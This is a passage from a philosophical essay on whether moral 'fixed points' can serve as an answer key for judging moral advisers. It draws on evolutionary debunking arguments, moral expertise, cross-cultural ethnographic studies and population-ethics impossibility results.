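Cummins could still ask how the tester came to know the ten propositions. If they seem true on reflection, the tester is relying on intuition. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would answer that the tester knows them by understanding the concepts. But people seem to judge whether they have understood a concept partly by what strikes them as obviously true of it, so conceptual understanding may not be a source of knowledge separate from intuition.

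Avner Baz, an ordinary language philosopher whose work Irikefe discusses, suggests a way to check understanding. He thinks people can calibrate their use of words in everyday life because other speakers constrain it, though he denies that this works for philosophers' imaginary cases. For example, other people will soon correct a child who says it is wrong to wear odd socks. Such calibration shows that someone is talking intelligibly and to the point, which normally falls well short of showing that what they say is true. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the fixed points are an exception, because they are true and anyone who fully understands "wrong" is disposed to affirm them. If they are wrong, a whole community could teach its children a false moral belief by correcting them, as slaveholding communities did.

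Another suggestion is to check one kind of judgment against another. Brian Weatherson observes that people can do this with perception because sight and touch are separate senses, but that intuition doesn't seem to divide into separate faculties. Irikefe replies that touch needs checking as well, so using it to check sight would be like testing one uncalibrated thermometer with another. That is true, but two untested thermometers of different makes are better than one. If they agree, either both are right or both are off by the same amount, and a matching error is unlikely unless they share a defect. Moral judges who grew up in very different societies are perhaps the closest equivalent, and if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, nearly all of them endorse the fixed points.

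### The Remarkable Coincidence Argument

However different their societies, all these judges have the same evolutionary ancestry. If natural selection gave everyone the same mistaken convictions, their agreement would be no more reassuring than agreement between two thermometers from one faulty batch. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set out this worry in five steps, as the Remarkable Coincidence Argument. In paraphrase:

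1. Moral concepts put no limits on the content of morality, so an indefinitely large number of incompatible moral systems could each, as far as the concepts go, be the true one.
2. Evolution has led people to accept only a small subset of these systems.
3. If moral nonnaturalism is true, one moral system is uniquely correct, and its truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. With so many conceptually possible systems, the odds that evolution pushed people towards the correct one are extremely low.
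5. So if nonnaturalism is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's moral beliefs were largely right.

Sharon Street writes that normative truths "might be anything" as far as our normative concepts alone can settle. Survival might be bad, and the fact that someone has helped you might be a reason to hurt them. Street thinks both claims are false, perhaps even necessarily false, but says that our concepts alone don't make them so. Boschert (2017), in *The Epistemic Status of Moral Conceptual Truths*, quotes an illustration from Katia Vavova in which morality is about throwing ourselves off cliffs. Evolution would still have inclined us to think it was about survival, because ancestors who thought otherwise would have left few descendants.

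In *Dissolving the Debunker's Puzzle*, Cuneo (2014) calls Street's claim the No Content Thesis and rejects it. On his view, the fixed points belong to every moral system, so nobody needed luck to avoid a moral system that permits people to torture anyone who inconveniences them. He calls the fixed points "epistemic anchors" for correcting other moral beliefs.

This reply would protect the answer key but not the adviser's opinion on assisted dying. Suppose that morality consisted of yes-or-no answers to thirty unrelated questions, and that the fixed points settled ten of them. There would be about a billion possible sets of answers. More than a million of those would agree with every fixed point, and a critic could repeat the argument on them. Real moral questions are connected, so people can infer some answers from others, and presumably fewer sets would remain. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau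 concede, when they discuss disagreement, that the fixed points don't by themselves defend other moral beliefs.

Cuneo has another reply that would cover more of morality. Following William FitzPatrick, he distinguishes two claims about evolution. The extreme one is that evolution deeply shaped the content of all our moral beliefs without regard to their truth, and that no later reflection guided by moral facts has independently influenced them. The modest one is that evolution probably shaped some suspect beliefs in this way, such as those about racial purity, rigid gender roles and clan loyalty. Cuneo says Street needs the extreme claim, but that evolutionary biology doesn't make it more likely than the modest one. People may have inherited only some general intellectual and emotional capacities and then trained them to recognise moral truths, much as they learned non-linear algebra, which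 played no part in the evolution of their ancestors' minds.

Cuneo is right that biologists can't show that moral reflection has failed to track moral facts, because biology doesn't study moral facts. For the same reason, they can't show that it has succeeded. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof, and engineers who rely on the result find out whether the bridge stays up. It isn't clear what comparable check is available to someone who has reflected carefully on assisted dying.

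### Whether evolution also shaped what seems conceptual

Critics could also ask whether evolution has inclined people to mistake certain moral beliefs for conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that it might have, but see little reason to think so, because the belief that a proposition is a conceptual truth is so abstract that natural selection is unlikely to have acted on it. They think the ability to recognise conceptual truths grew out of more general powers of reasoning that were useful to our ancestors. The ability to do set theory arose in the same way, and probably didn't itself help anyone have more children. They add that the ability to recognise conceptual truths has proved generally reliable in a range of contexts, so people can reasonably trust it in this one unless someone gives them a reason not to.

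This answer may be about the wrong belief. Natural selection probably did not favour the belief that the wrongness of killing for fun is a *conceptual* truth, but it could easily have favoured a strong aversion to killing members of one's own group. If that aversion makes people bewildered when someone denies that such killing is wrong, and they take their bewilderment as a sign of conceptual truth, then evolution has indirectly influenced what they classify as a conceptual truth.

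Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's answer is also a calibration argument. They trust the ability to recognise conceptual truths in moral cases because it has worked in other cases, such as the one about sets. This is reasonable, but torture arouses strong feelings that sets don't, so the ability might work less well on torture. The hospital has to make the same sort of inference about its adviser, and it can't treat their success with sets as independent proof that such inferences work in morality.

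### Whether our moral concepts could easily have been different

Boschert accepts, for the sake of argument, that the fixed points are conceptual truths but denies that this makes people's knowledge of them secure. The objection relies on *safety*, the idea that a person knows something only if their belief couldn't easily have been false. In an example from David Manley, someone hears a lark and believes it is a lark, but lark-imitators are nearby. The belief is true but unsafe, because the person could easily have heard an imitation and believed the same thing.

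Necessary truths need a more careful version of the condition. Someone who decides by coin toss that 91 isn't prime doesn't know it, even though the belief couldn't have been false. Manley's revised condition can handle this case because it also counts false beliefs in closely related propositions. The coin could easily have landed the other way and led the person to believe that 91 is prime.

Boschert thinks morality evolved to help people cooperate, and that emotions such as guilt shaped our moral concepts. If our ancestors' emotions or social arrangements had been slightly different, our concepts might have been different too. Boschert imagines three such histories. In one, people distinguish several kinds of cheating. They condemn a man who skips the hunt and then eats the meat, but not a man who has borrowed a woman's tool and later refuses to lend her his own. In another, people feel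 less guilt after cheating. In the third, they cooperate mainly because it makes them happy, and much less from fear of guilt. In each history, people might have developed a concept, WRONG*, that resembles ours but doesn't guarantee that cheating is wrong. Boschert concludes that we could easily have had false beliefs about the propositions we now regard as moral conceptual truths, and so don't know them.

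The conclusion doesn't quite follow. People with the concept WRONG* who find nothing wrong* in the man's refusal to lend his tool are thinking about something other than wrongness, so they aren't mistaken about wrongness. Similarly, if English speakers had used "bachelor" only for unmarried men over thirty, they would have been right to deny that an unmarried man of 25 was a bachelor. This doesn't threaten anyone's actual knowledge that all unmarried men are bachelors. Boschert's histories do raise the question of why anyone should follow WRONG instead of WRONG*, which is a milder version of the challenge about WRONG-anti.

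A tester could still have been lucky in another way. Someone who grew up in a slaveholding family might have had our concept of wrongness but rejected the anchor about placing heavy burdens on people merely because of how they look. It is much harder to imagine an upbringing that would have led the same person to reject the anchor about killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire. Both anchors may be equally true, and even equally necessary, but whether a tester accepts the one about appearance depends more on the luck of when they were born.

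### Setting every moral belief aside

A critic might refuse to let the tester use any moral belief until someone has shown, without moral assumptions, that moral judgment is reliable. Vavova objects that if people set aside every moral belief, they have nothing left by which to judge whether their moral beliefs are reliable. This is a problem for the critic too. Someone who says that evolution has probably led us to false moral beliefs is saying that the beliefs that helped our ancestors survive differ from the moral truth, which requires some idea of the moral truth. Similarly, a person with no idea how cold ice water is has no basis for saying that a thermometer reads it wrongly.

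The critic could instead make the weaker claim that people have no reason to think their moral beliefs are reliable. But if a belief needs support from wholly outside its own source, perception doesn't meet that standard either, as the earlier discussion of epistemic circularity showed, and few people would stop trusting their eyes for that reason. So Vavova's point helps to justify starting from some moral beliefs, but it doesn't tell a tester which ones, and a slaveholder could have used it to defend his own list.

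### Identifying a better judge without an independent check

Before a hospital appoints a moral adviser, it needs to know whether that adviser is more likely to be right than the other applicants or its own staff. It doesn't have to vindicate human moral judgment as a whole. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that nobody is currently in a position to know who is more likely to be right about controversial moral questions. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) sets out McGrath's reasoning and replies to it.

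McGrath accepts that a belief can be knowledge even when the public disputes it. People argue about evolution and global warming, but anyone can find out what the relevant experts think. In ethics, she says, there may be experts but we can't identify them, because there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting things right. Philosophers who study moral questions at length don't agree on the answers. She says that being raised by virtuous people who seldom discuss arguments might be as good a moral training as taking ethics courses. She concludes that our controversial moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge.

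Sherman is more troubled by her premise that we have as much reason to suspect ourselves of error on these questions as to suspect those who disagree with us. If everyone's moral opinion deserved equal weight, and our only evidence were a 2014 Gallup poll of Americans, we should more or less suspend judgment about physician-assisted suicide and be highly confident that human cloning is wrong. Counting the opinions of the dead would make the problem worse. David Killoren has suggested that most of the people in history whose judgment we should respect as much as our own probably found slavery acceptable.

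McGrath has since made an exception that helps avoid this result. In response to Nathan King, she agreed that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of opponents who profited from the slave trade. As Sherman points out, nobody has an independent check showing that financial interests distort *moral* opinions. But they distort opinions on other subjects, and it would be odd if they didn't distort moral ones too. A tester can use such evidence because people can find out who profits from slavery without first agreeing on whether it is wrong.

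Sherman proposes that one side of a dispute may claim an advantage of this sort if most people with an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage, those who lack it would probably have to admit as much if they thought about it, and there is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed. One of his examples is open-mindedness. People who refuse to consider that they might be mistaken are unlikely to correct their mistakes, and even dogmatic people see this in their opponents. They may not see it in themselves because they believe it would be wrong to doubt their faith. Sherman thinks that advantages like this support his own views on same-sex marriage and the equality of women. He has also heard moving sermons on both subjects, and most people who heard them agree with him, but he doesn't count this as an advantage because his opponents would call it indoctrination.

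Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence for his claims about his opponents, and that he hasn't shown that people on his own side are free of equally serious faults. He therefore treats such explanations as hypotheses to test. On the hospital's question, he sometimes wonders whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide partly because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have had to face death should approve of it more often, other things being equal. He might vote to legalise it in Massachusetts, partly to see whether attitudes shifted, but says he should be much less certain about a constitutional right to it throughout the United States.

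If a survey confirmed his prediction, the hospital would have some reason to discount opposition from people who can't bear to think about dying. It still wouldn't know that assisted dying was permissible, because the judgment of people close to death may be distorted too, for example by a fear of becoming a burden. The hospital could check its adviser for both sources of error without knowing the right answer, but it could use Sherman's method only to identify whose judgment to suspect.

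The fixed points are hardly controversial, but they do not seem to provide the check that McGrath thinks is missing, because nobody consults a moral adviser about matters like recreational slaughter. People can check a weather forecaster on the very claims for which they consult her, for example by looking out of the window on Tuesday to see whether she was right about rain. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that people have little need of experts where knowledge is widespread, as with adding single-digit numbers. Nearly everyone knows that there is a moral presumption against deceiving or injuring people, so a moral expert has to know significantly more than that.

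### When agreement defines competence

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer the problem of disagreement by counting anyone who rejects a moral fixed point as less than fully competent, so on their view fully competent people cannot disagree about the fixed points. Geologists are similarly right to remain confident that the Earth is more than 7,000 years old even though tens of millions of people deny it, because those people are badly placed to judge.

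Suppose a hospital asks a hundred people whether it is wrong to humiliate others purely for pleasure, and 96 say yes. On Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view, the other four are not fully competent, so the hospital can report that every fully competent respondent agreed. It could have reported the same if only 55 had said yes. This way of counting guarantees unanimity, so the unanimity is no evidence that the anchor is true, though the original figure of 96 out of 100 is at least some evidence.

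Either side of the dispute over assisted dying could use the same method. Opponents, for example, could declare it a conceptual truth that killing a patient who asks to die is wrong, classify everyone who disagrees as conceptually deficient, and then claim that all competent judges agree. Most people would rightly object that neither side's claim is a conceptual truth, but they would need a reason other than the supposed agreement of competent judges.

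Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have other reasons for their list, including the four marks and the theory of concepts, so their argument that the fixed points are true isn't circular. But their notion of competence causes a problem when a tester uses it to interpret a score. If being competent partly means being disposed to affirm the fixed points, a judge who affirms them all has met that part of the definition. The hospital learns nothing from this about how the judge will handle assisted dying unless it also has evidence of competence in some other sense.

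An examiner can find out whether a geology student understands radioactive decay without asking how old the student thinks the Earth is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest a comparable way to assess moral judges when they say that people who reject fixed points often suffer from bias, prejudice, irrationality, factual ignorance or limited imagination. An examiner could look for most of these faults without asking about the fixed points. The error theorist is again the hard case, because their only visible fault may be accepting arguments that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think are unsound. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau regard error theorists as less reliable than themselves about morality but admit that they haven't shown this.

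The usual signs of expertise are not much help here. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce list track record, formal qualifications, reputation and consensus among experts, and observe that all presuppose agreement about how to measure reliability. They also describe a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in almost a hundred countries, most of whom believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what a moral expert is.

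G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu took a more promising approach in 2019, proposing six capacities that a reliable moral judge needs. Bina and colleagues give an example of one of these, logical competence. Someone believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, however mild the corruption, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that her favourite should not be punished. An examiner doesn't need an opinion about how to treat corruption to see that this person has to give up one of her beliefs. The table applies all six capacities to the hospital's adviser.

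| Capacity | What the hospital could check | Does marking it require a moral verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Whether the adviser's views on refusing treatment and on assisted dying contradict each other | No |
| Conceptual understanding | Whether the adviser can explain how an act can be pro tanto wrong and still be the right thing to do | No, unless the examiner also requires the adviser to affirm fixed points |
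| Empirical competence | Whether the adviser knows which symptoms palliative care can relieve | No |
| Openness to revision | Whether the adviser takes new evidence and objections seriously | Not usually, though examiners may disagree about which objections are serious |
| Empathic understanding | Whether patients and relatives recognise the adviser's description of their situation | No |
| Avoidance of bias | Whether the adviser's verdict changes for irrelevant reasons | Sometimes |

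Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as letting something irrelevant to a moral judgment affect it. The wording of a question is clearly irrelevant, since nobody thinks assisted dying becomes wrong when an examiner rephrases the question. They also say that people shouldn't favour their relatives in public matters. That is probably right, but it is a moral claim, so an examiner who marks an adviser down for violating it relies on another moral answer that someone has to know.

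A person could also have most of these capacities and still make terrible moral judgments. An intelligent sadist might reason well, know the facts and understand how his victims feel. Bina and colleagues add that if philosophers define expertise by procedure and don't claim that experts reach objective moral knowledge, they can't use knowledge to explain what makes experts better. For the hospital, the capacities are evidence of reliability only if people who have them tend to reach true verdicts, which it can check directly only on questions with known answers.

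The anchors could help with this if examiners finish scoring people's capacities before seeing anyone's moral verdicts, because it is easy to find faults in the reasoning of a person who has just denied that torture is wrong. Examiners could score a large group on logic, factual knowledge and empathy, and then ask them about the fixed points. If almost all of the highest scorers affirmed the fixed points, and the lowest scorers did so less often, the agreement would be a discovery, because it could have turned out otherwise. Error theorists would stay in the group, and many would presumably do well on logic, so their denials would count against the anchors.

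## How many fixed points there are

A tester can derive endless moral fixed points from a single one. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, it is also wrong to do so on Monday or on Tuesday. But a judge who gets a thousand of these propositions right has shown little more than a judge who gets one right, so a tester can't say how many fixed points there are without deciding when two propositions count as one.

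### When two propositions count as one

The simplest method is to count every differently worded proposition as a separate fixed point. The number then has no upper limit, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could have added more examples to their ten.

Counting fixed points by underlying principle gives a smaller number. Torture on Monday and torture on Tuesday count once, because the same principle explains why both are wrong. Five of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's ten propositions look like applications of a principle against seriously harming people for trivial reasons. They are the ones about recreational killing, humiliation, torture, burdens imposed for someone's looks, and mass killing to satisfy a mild desire. The others concern promises, gratitude, aid, justice and the weight of other people's interests, which makes six principles altogether. But moral theories disagree about what the underlying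 principles are. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being, would say that a single principle explains all ten. Ross thought there were several principles, and that no more basic principle explained them. A tester who counts by principle therefore has to take a side in that dispute before testing anyone.

A tester could instead count two propositions as different if a judge could get one right and the other wrong. A slaveholder, for example, could accept the anchor about mass killing and reject the one about people's looks, so the two would count separately even though one principle may explain both.

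The word "could" needs to be restricted, though. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. One can imagine a judge with a similar blind spot about torture, and then torture on Monday and torture on Tuesday would count separately again. Nobody seems to be like this, so a tester should ask whether real judges ever make one mistake without the other.

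This seems the best method for the hospital, because a second anchor is worth adding only if an adviser who passed the first might fail it. It is also the hardest to use, because if nearly everyone affirms all the fixed points, there are too few mistakes to show which ones tend to occur together. The answer may also depend on the judges. Some judges in a slaveholding society might pass one anchor and fail another, even if nobody does so in a society whose members all learn at school that racism is wrong.

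### The published lists

Philosophers' lists of basic moral principles are all fairly short. Robert Audi extended Ross's list of duties in *The Good in the Right* (2004). Bernard Gert, in *Common Morality* (2004), listed ten rules that he thought were already part of ordinary moral thinking. The table compares these with the lists by Sidgwick, Ross, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau.

| List | Number | Contents | Standing claimed |
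|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Usually three | Judge similar cases alike; care as much about one's future good as one's present good; give other people's good the same weight as one's own | Self-evident, with the highest certainty available |
| Ross | Seven | Keep promises; make amends; show gratitude; distribute happiness justly; help others; improve oneself; do not injure others | Self-evident duties that other duties can outweigh; possibly incomplete |
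| Audi | Ten | Ross's seven, plus truthfulness, protecting freedom, and treating people in a respectful manner | Self-evident, though a deeper principle may also support them |
| Gert | Ten | Do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure, deceive or cheat; keep promises; obey the law; do your duty | Rules that impartial rational people would support, with justified exceptions |
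| Cuneo and Shafer-Landau | Ten examples | Six kinds of wrongdoing, plus gratitude, easy aid, costless justice, and the weight of others' interests | Conceptual truths; explicitly incomplete |

The number of fixed points depends on how the principles are grouped. Sidgwick derived his principle of benevolence from two claims, that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view, and that a rational being should aim at good in general. Counting these separately would give four axioms instead of three. Ross listed six headings and got seven duties by dividing the first into keeping promises and making amends. He also suggested that justice, self-improvement and helping others come under a general duty to produce good, which would reduce the list to five.

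The lists also divide the same subject differently. Ross covers harm with one duty, Gert uses five rules, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give five examples. Gert has no rule about helping people in distress, because he treats helping as a moral ideal that people should encourage but not generally demand. So it is a coincidence that three of the lists have ten items, and it doesn't suggest that ten is the right number.

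A tester can't simply pool the lists, because different philosophers claim different things for their lists. Gert doesn't say that "Obey the law" is self-evident or a conceptual truth, and philosophical anarchists, who deny that people have a general duty to obey it, don't seem confused about morality. Sidgwick refused to count promise-keeping as an axiom, while Ross thought it was as evident as anything in ethics. If a tester merged the overlapping items and removed those that many careful people reject, about seven broad principles would probably remain, concerning harm, promises, deception, gratitude, amends, aid and fairness. This count is rough, since another tester could reasonably divide harm into killing, injuring and humiliating.

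### What most societies endorse

Philosophers wrote all five lists, and four of the five come from the past hundred years. Anthropologists have looked for moral rules in a much wider range of places. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of living together. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as morally good.

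The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The researchers used 60 societies from a random sample spread across six regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from works published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and all three discussed their disagreements.

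In 961 of the 962 observations, the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words. They listed words and phrases connected with each of the seven values, such as "clan", "gallant" and "split the difference", and looked for them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive classifies under ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each study found the value.

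| Value | Curry and colleagues, 60 societies, read by people | Alfano and colleagues, same 60, by word count | Alfano and colleagues, all 256, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word count also includes generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
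| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

A low figure doesn't mean the remaining societies disapproved. Only nine of the 60 societies had a paragraph praising fair division, but none had one condemning it. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so many of the gaps probably come from what ethnographers happened to write down. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes among the biases of studies that rely on coded ethnographies, in a discussion of research on moralising gods.

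The score of 961 out of 962 is also partly a result of lenient coding rules. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The third coder's initial agreement with the other two was only moderate, at 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fair division it was 0.14, mainly because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind. However, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all. None of them saw disapproval where another saw approval, so stricter rules would probably have reduced the number of observations without producing many negative ones.

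The word counts are much less reliable. In the original 60 societies, the software correctly identified 110 paragraphs about family values and wrongly identified another 469. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are too high, but argue that the method probably overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the values should be roughly as common in the 196 additional societies as in the original 60. This correction is sensible, but it means the second study adds less evidence than you would expect from its size.

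Alfano and colleagues also found some apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that Pashtun children were encouraged to steal from other houses and from one another, and another reported that the Navajo did not think a gift created a moral obligation to give something back. The researchers think most such cases involve one value competing with another, as when people admire a thief's courage. Curry and colleagues had similarly predicted that people would condemn cooperation only when it got in the way of some larger form of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study by Curry and colleagues, wasn't sure what would refute their theory. Allowing for competing values makes his worry more serious, because a determined theorist can describe almost any counterexample as a conflict of values. The !Kung San of southern Africa are harder to explain this way, because according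 to one ethnographer they attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity.

Even if the results are correct, they support only part of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list. Promises and gratitude come under reciprocity, but none of the seven behaviours corresponds to refraining from killing, torture or humiliation. Bloom, who noticed this omission, suspects that a visitor who punched someone in the face would have a lot to answer for in any community in the world. He adds that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may well be right that nearly all cultures condemn recreational slaughter, but these studies didn't test that claim.

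Wide endorsement also doesn't prove that a moral rule is true. Curry and colleagues found that societies differed considerably in who could own what. In some societies people could own slaves, so respecting property included respecting slaveholders' claims to them. The instructions for coders gave avenging a relative's death as an example of helping one's family. A tester who put every widely endorsed rule into the answer key might mark judges down for opposing blood feuds. And if morality-as-cooperation is the right explanation, people endorse these rules because the rules help them live together, and the rules would help whether or not they were true.

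Universal agreement is an even poorer guide to whether a proposition is a conceptual truth. People in every society presumably know that a person who goes long enough without water will die, but that is a fact about bodies, and someone could understand the concept of water without knowing it.

### Certainty and content

Most of the rules that recur across societies are broad, and broad rules have exceptions. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau avoid exceptions by describing narrower cases. The following versions of a rule about promises show how each qualification removes some cases:

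1. *Breaking promises is wrong.* As an overall verdict, this is false, because of cases like the driver who breaks a promise to help an injured stranger.
2. *Breaking promises is pro tanto wrong.* The driver is no longer a counterexample, but the proposition no longer gives an overall verdict. Some people will still doubt that it is even pro tanto wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died.
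3. *Breaking a promise on which another person is relying is pro tanto wrong.* The promise to the dead friend drops out, and so does a promise that the other person has forgotten. Sidgwick's case of someone who made a promise because of false information remains, if the other person is counting on it.
4. *Breaking such a promise simply for convenience is pro tanto wrong.* The misinformed person drops out if the new information is their reason for breaking the promise. So does anyone who breaks a promise for the sake of conscience, to help somebody else, or to avoid a serious loss.

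The last version is essentially the one on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list. It still covers a man who leaves a friend waiting at the station because he is comfortable on the sofa, and it seems absurd to say that nothing counts against what he did.

Even this version may be too broad. Suppose a man promises to bring a gun to someone who is planning a murder, then stays home because it is raining. The other person was relying on him, and he broke the promise simply for convenience. Some people might say that breaking his word counts very slightly against him. Others will say, with good reason, that a promise to help with a murder never had any force. The tester can exclude this case by specifying that the promise was to do something innocent, and should probably add that the person made it freely.

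Each of these changes makes the proposition safer. Any act that is wrong under the narrower version is also wrong under the broader one, so the narrower version can't be false unless the broader one is too. For the same reason, it can't be more informative. The final version doesn't apply to a woman who promised her husband that he would never have to live in a nursing home and who can no longer lift him, because she isn't thinking of breaking her promise merely for convenience. Yet she is much more likely to ask for advice than the man on the sofa.

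A tester who kept adding qualifications might arrive at "Breaking a promise without adequate justification is wrong." Nobody could deny this, because a breach without adequate justification is wrongful by definition. Sidgwick complained that many supposed axioms of ethics are tautologies of this kind. "Give everyone what is theirs" amounts to "Give everyone what they ought to have," because what is theirs is whatever they ought to have. The claim that the higher parts of human nature should govern the lower is equally empty if "higher" means the parts that ought to govern.

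Sidgwick's complaint does not apply to most of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's propositions, because phrases such as "for pleasure" and "for convenience" describe motives without saying whether they are good. The proposition that people should act justly when doing so requires no sacrifice is a borderline case, since it is empty if acting justly only means treating others as one should, but not if justice means something more definite, such as dividing goods equally. Pleasants's certainty about killing has a similar problem because its exceptions are open-ended. The tester can avoid this problem by describing each case in terms that a judge with bad moral views would also accept. Someone who saw nothing wrong with humiliating a colleague could still agree that a remark was humiliating and that the speaker made it for fun.

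### When evident propositions conflict

A tester who wants more content might look for evident propositions that bear on large questions. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, seems to provide some, but certain propositions in the field that are very hard to deny individually can't all be true. Cowie's *A new argument for moral error theory* (2022) uses this conflict to argue that if there are moral fixed points, there may be no moral truths at all.

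The simplest conflict comes from Parfit. Let welfare be a number, with 100 for an excellent life and anything just above zero for a life barely worth living. Consider three populations:

- **A** has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100.
- **B** has the same 1,000 people at 100, plus another 999,000 people at 0.5.
- **Z** has 1,000,000 people, each with a welfare of 1.

B is A with some extra people, all of whose lives are worth living. Adding them takes nothing from anyone, so B seems not to be worse than A. Z has a higher total than B (1,000,000 against 599,500) and a higher average (1 against about 0.6), and its people are all equally well off, so Z seems not to be worse than B. If Z is not worse than B and B is not worse than A, then presumably Z is not worse than A. But Z replaces a thousand excellent lives with a million that are barely worth living, and most people are confident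 that this is worse. Parfit called the opposite view the *repugnant conclusion*.

At least one of these four judgments has to be false. Cowie doesn't rest his argument on this example, because philosophers have questioned its assumptions and some have come to think that the conclusion is not so repugnant. He uses a stronger result from the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that five weaker conditions conflict. Roughly, and with other things equal, they are:

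- *Egalitarian Dominance:* if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one in which everybody is better off is better.
- *Non-Elitism:* making one person slightly better off than everyone else can't justify leaving enough other people much worse off.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority:* a slight gain for one person can't outweigh the difference between very good lives and barely good ones for enough other people.
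- *Weak Non-Sadism:* there is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living would be at least as good as adding those.
- *Weak Quality Addition:* there is some population of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

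Cowie takes as given Arrhenius's proof that the five propositions can't all be true, and asks what would follow if they were all conceptual truths. He thinks they have Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's four marks of conceptual truth about as clearly as the listed fixed points do. For instance, it is baffling to hear someone deny Egalitarian Dominance. But if the concept of goodness guarantees all five, then nothing could be good, just as nothing could be a round square, and every claim that something is good would be false.

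It matters that the argument is about concepts. If an expert convinced someone that one and one don't make two, that person might reasonably stop trusting all their mathematical beliefs, but some of those beliefs could still be true. Cowie therefore doesn't think he can establish error theory just by showing that people would have to give up something very evident. Showing that people's basic explanatory principles conflict isn't enough either, since they could revise the principles. A contradiction in the concept of goodness would be different, because nobody could make any judgment about goodness without using that concept.

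A tester who adopted the conditional reading to avoid Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory would still face Cowie's argument. On that reading, the concept guarantees only that *if anything is good or bad*, the five conditions hold. Since they can't all hold, it follows that nothing is good or bad.

The obvious reply is that at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions is not a fixed point. Cowie says that this isn't enough, because one of them must also be *false*, and he finds it hard to see how a rational and competent person could reject any of them. He tends to illustrate this with Egalitarian Dominance, which is the easiest to accept. Non-Elitism takes most people several readings to understand, and someone who denied it would be more likely to leave us puzzled about what it meant than bewildered that anyone could deny it. Cowie answers that the difference is superficial, since Cuneo and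 Shafer-Landau's propositions also look complicated when written in formal logic. That is true, but the claim that it is wrong to kill many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire can also be stated simply, and people understood it before anyone formalised it. But the short versions of Arrhenius's conditions leave out details on which the proof depends.

Some arithmetic supports this reply. If five propositions can't all be true, the probability that at least one is false is 1. That probability can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, so at least one proposition must have at least a 20 per cent chance of being false. Nobody who accepts the proof can consistently be 95 per cent confident of all five. A tester can therefore rule out putting all five in the answer key, even without knowing which are false.

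Cowie could accept this and blame the belief that anything is good. He also considers two ways to avoid concluding that nothing is good. One is to allow several rival systems that each give up a different condition, but every such system would deny something that seems obviously true. The other is to replace the concept of goodness with a similar one that doesn't lead to a contradiction, but this would concede that nothing is good in the original sense. He finds it hard to say exactly what is wrong with replacing the concept.

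The history of set theory makes both demotion and replacement look more attractive. When Russell found a contradiction in Frege's principle about sets, mathematicians generally adopted more restrictive principles and kept most of what they had believed, rather than concluding that there were no sets. It hardly matters to a working mathematician whether they corrected the old concept of a set or replaced it. Philosophers could similarly restrict one of Arrhenius's conditions. Their disagreement about which one to restrict is a reason to be unsure about population ethics, but a rather weak reason to conclude that nothing is good.

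Cowie says that his argument depends on there being substantive conceptual truths in ethics and on some of them being inconsistent, and he doesn't claim to have proved either. He also admits that it is hard to apply the four marks to a proposition without already having decided whether it is a conceptual truth. So people who disagree about whether Non-Elitism belongs on the list can't use the marks to settle the matter, which makes the fixed points hard to count.

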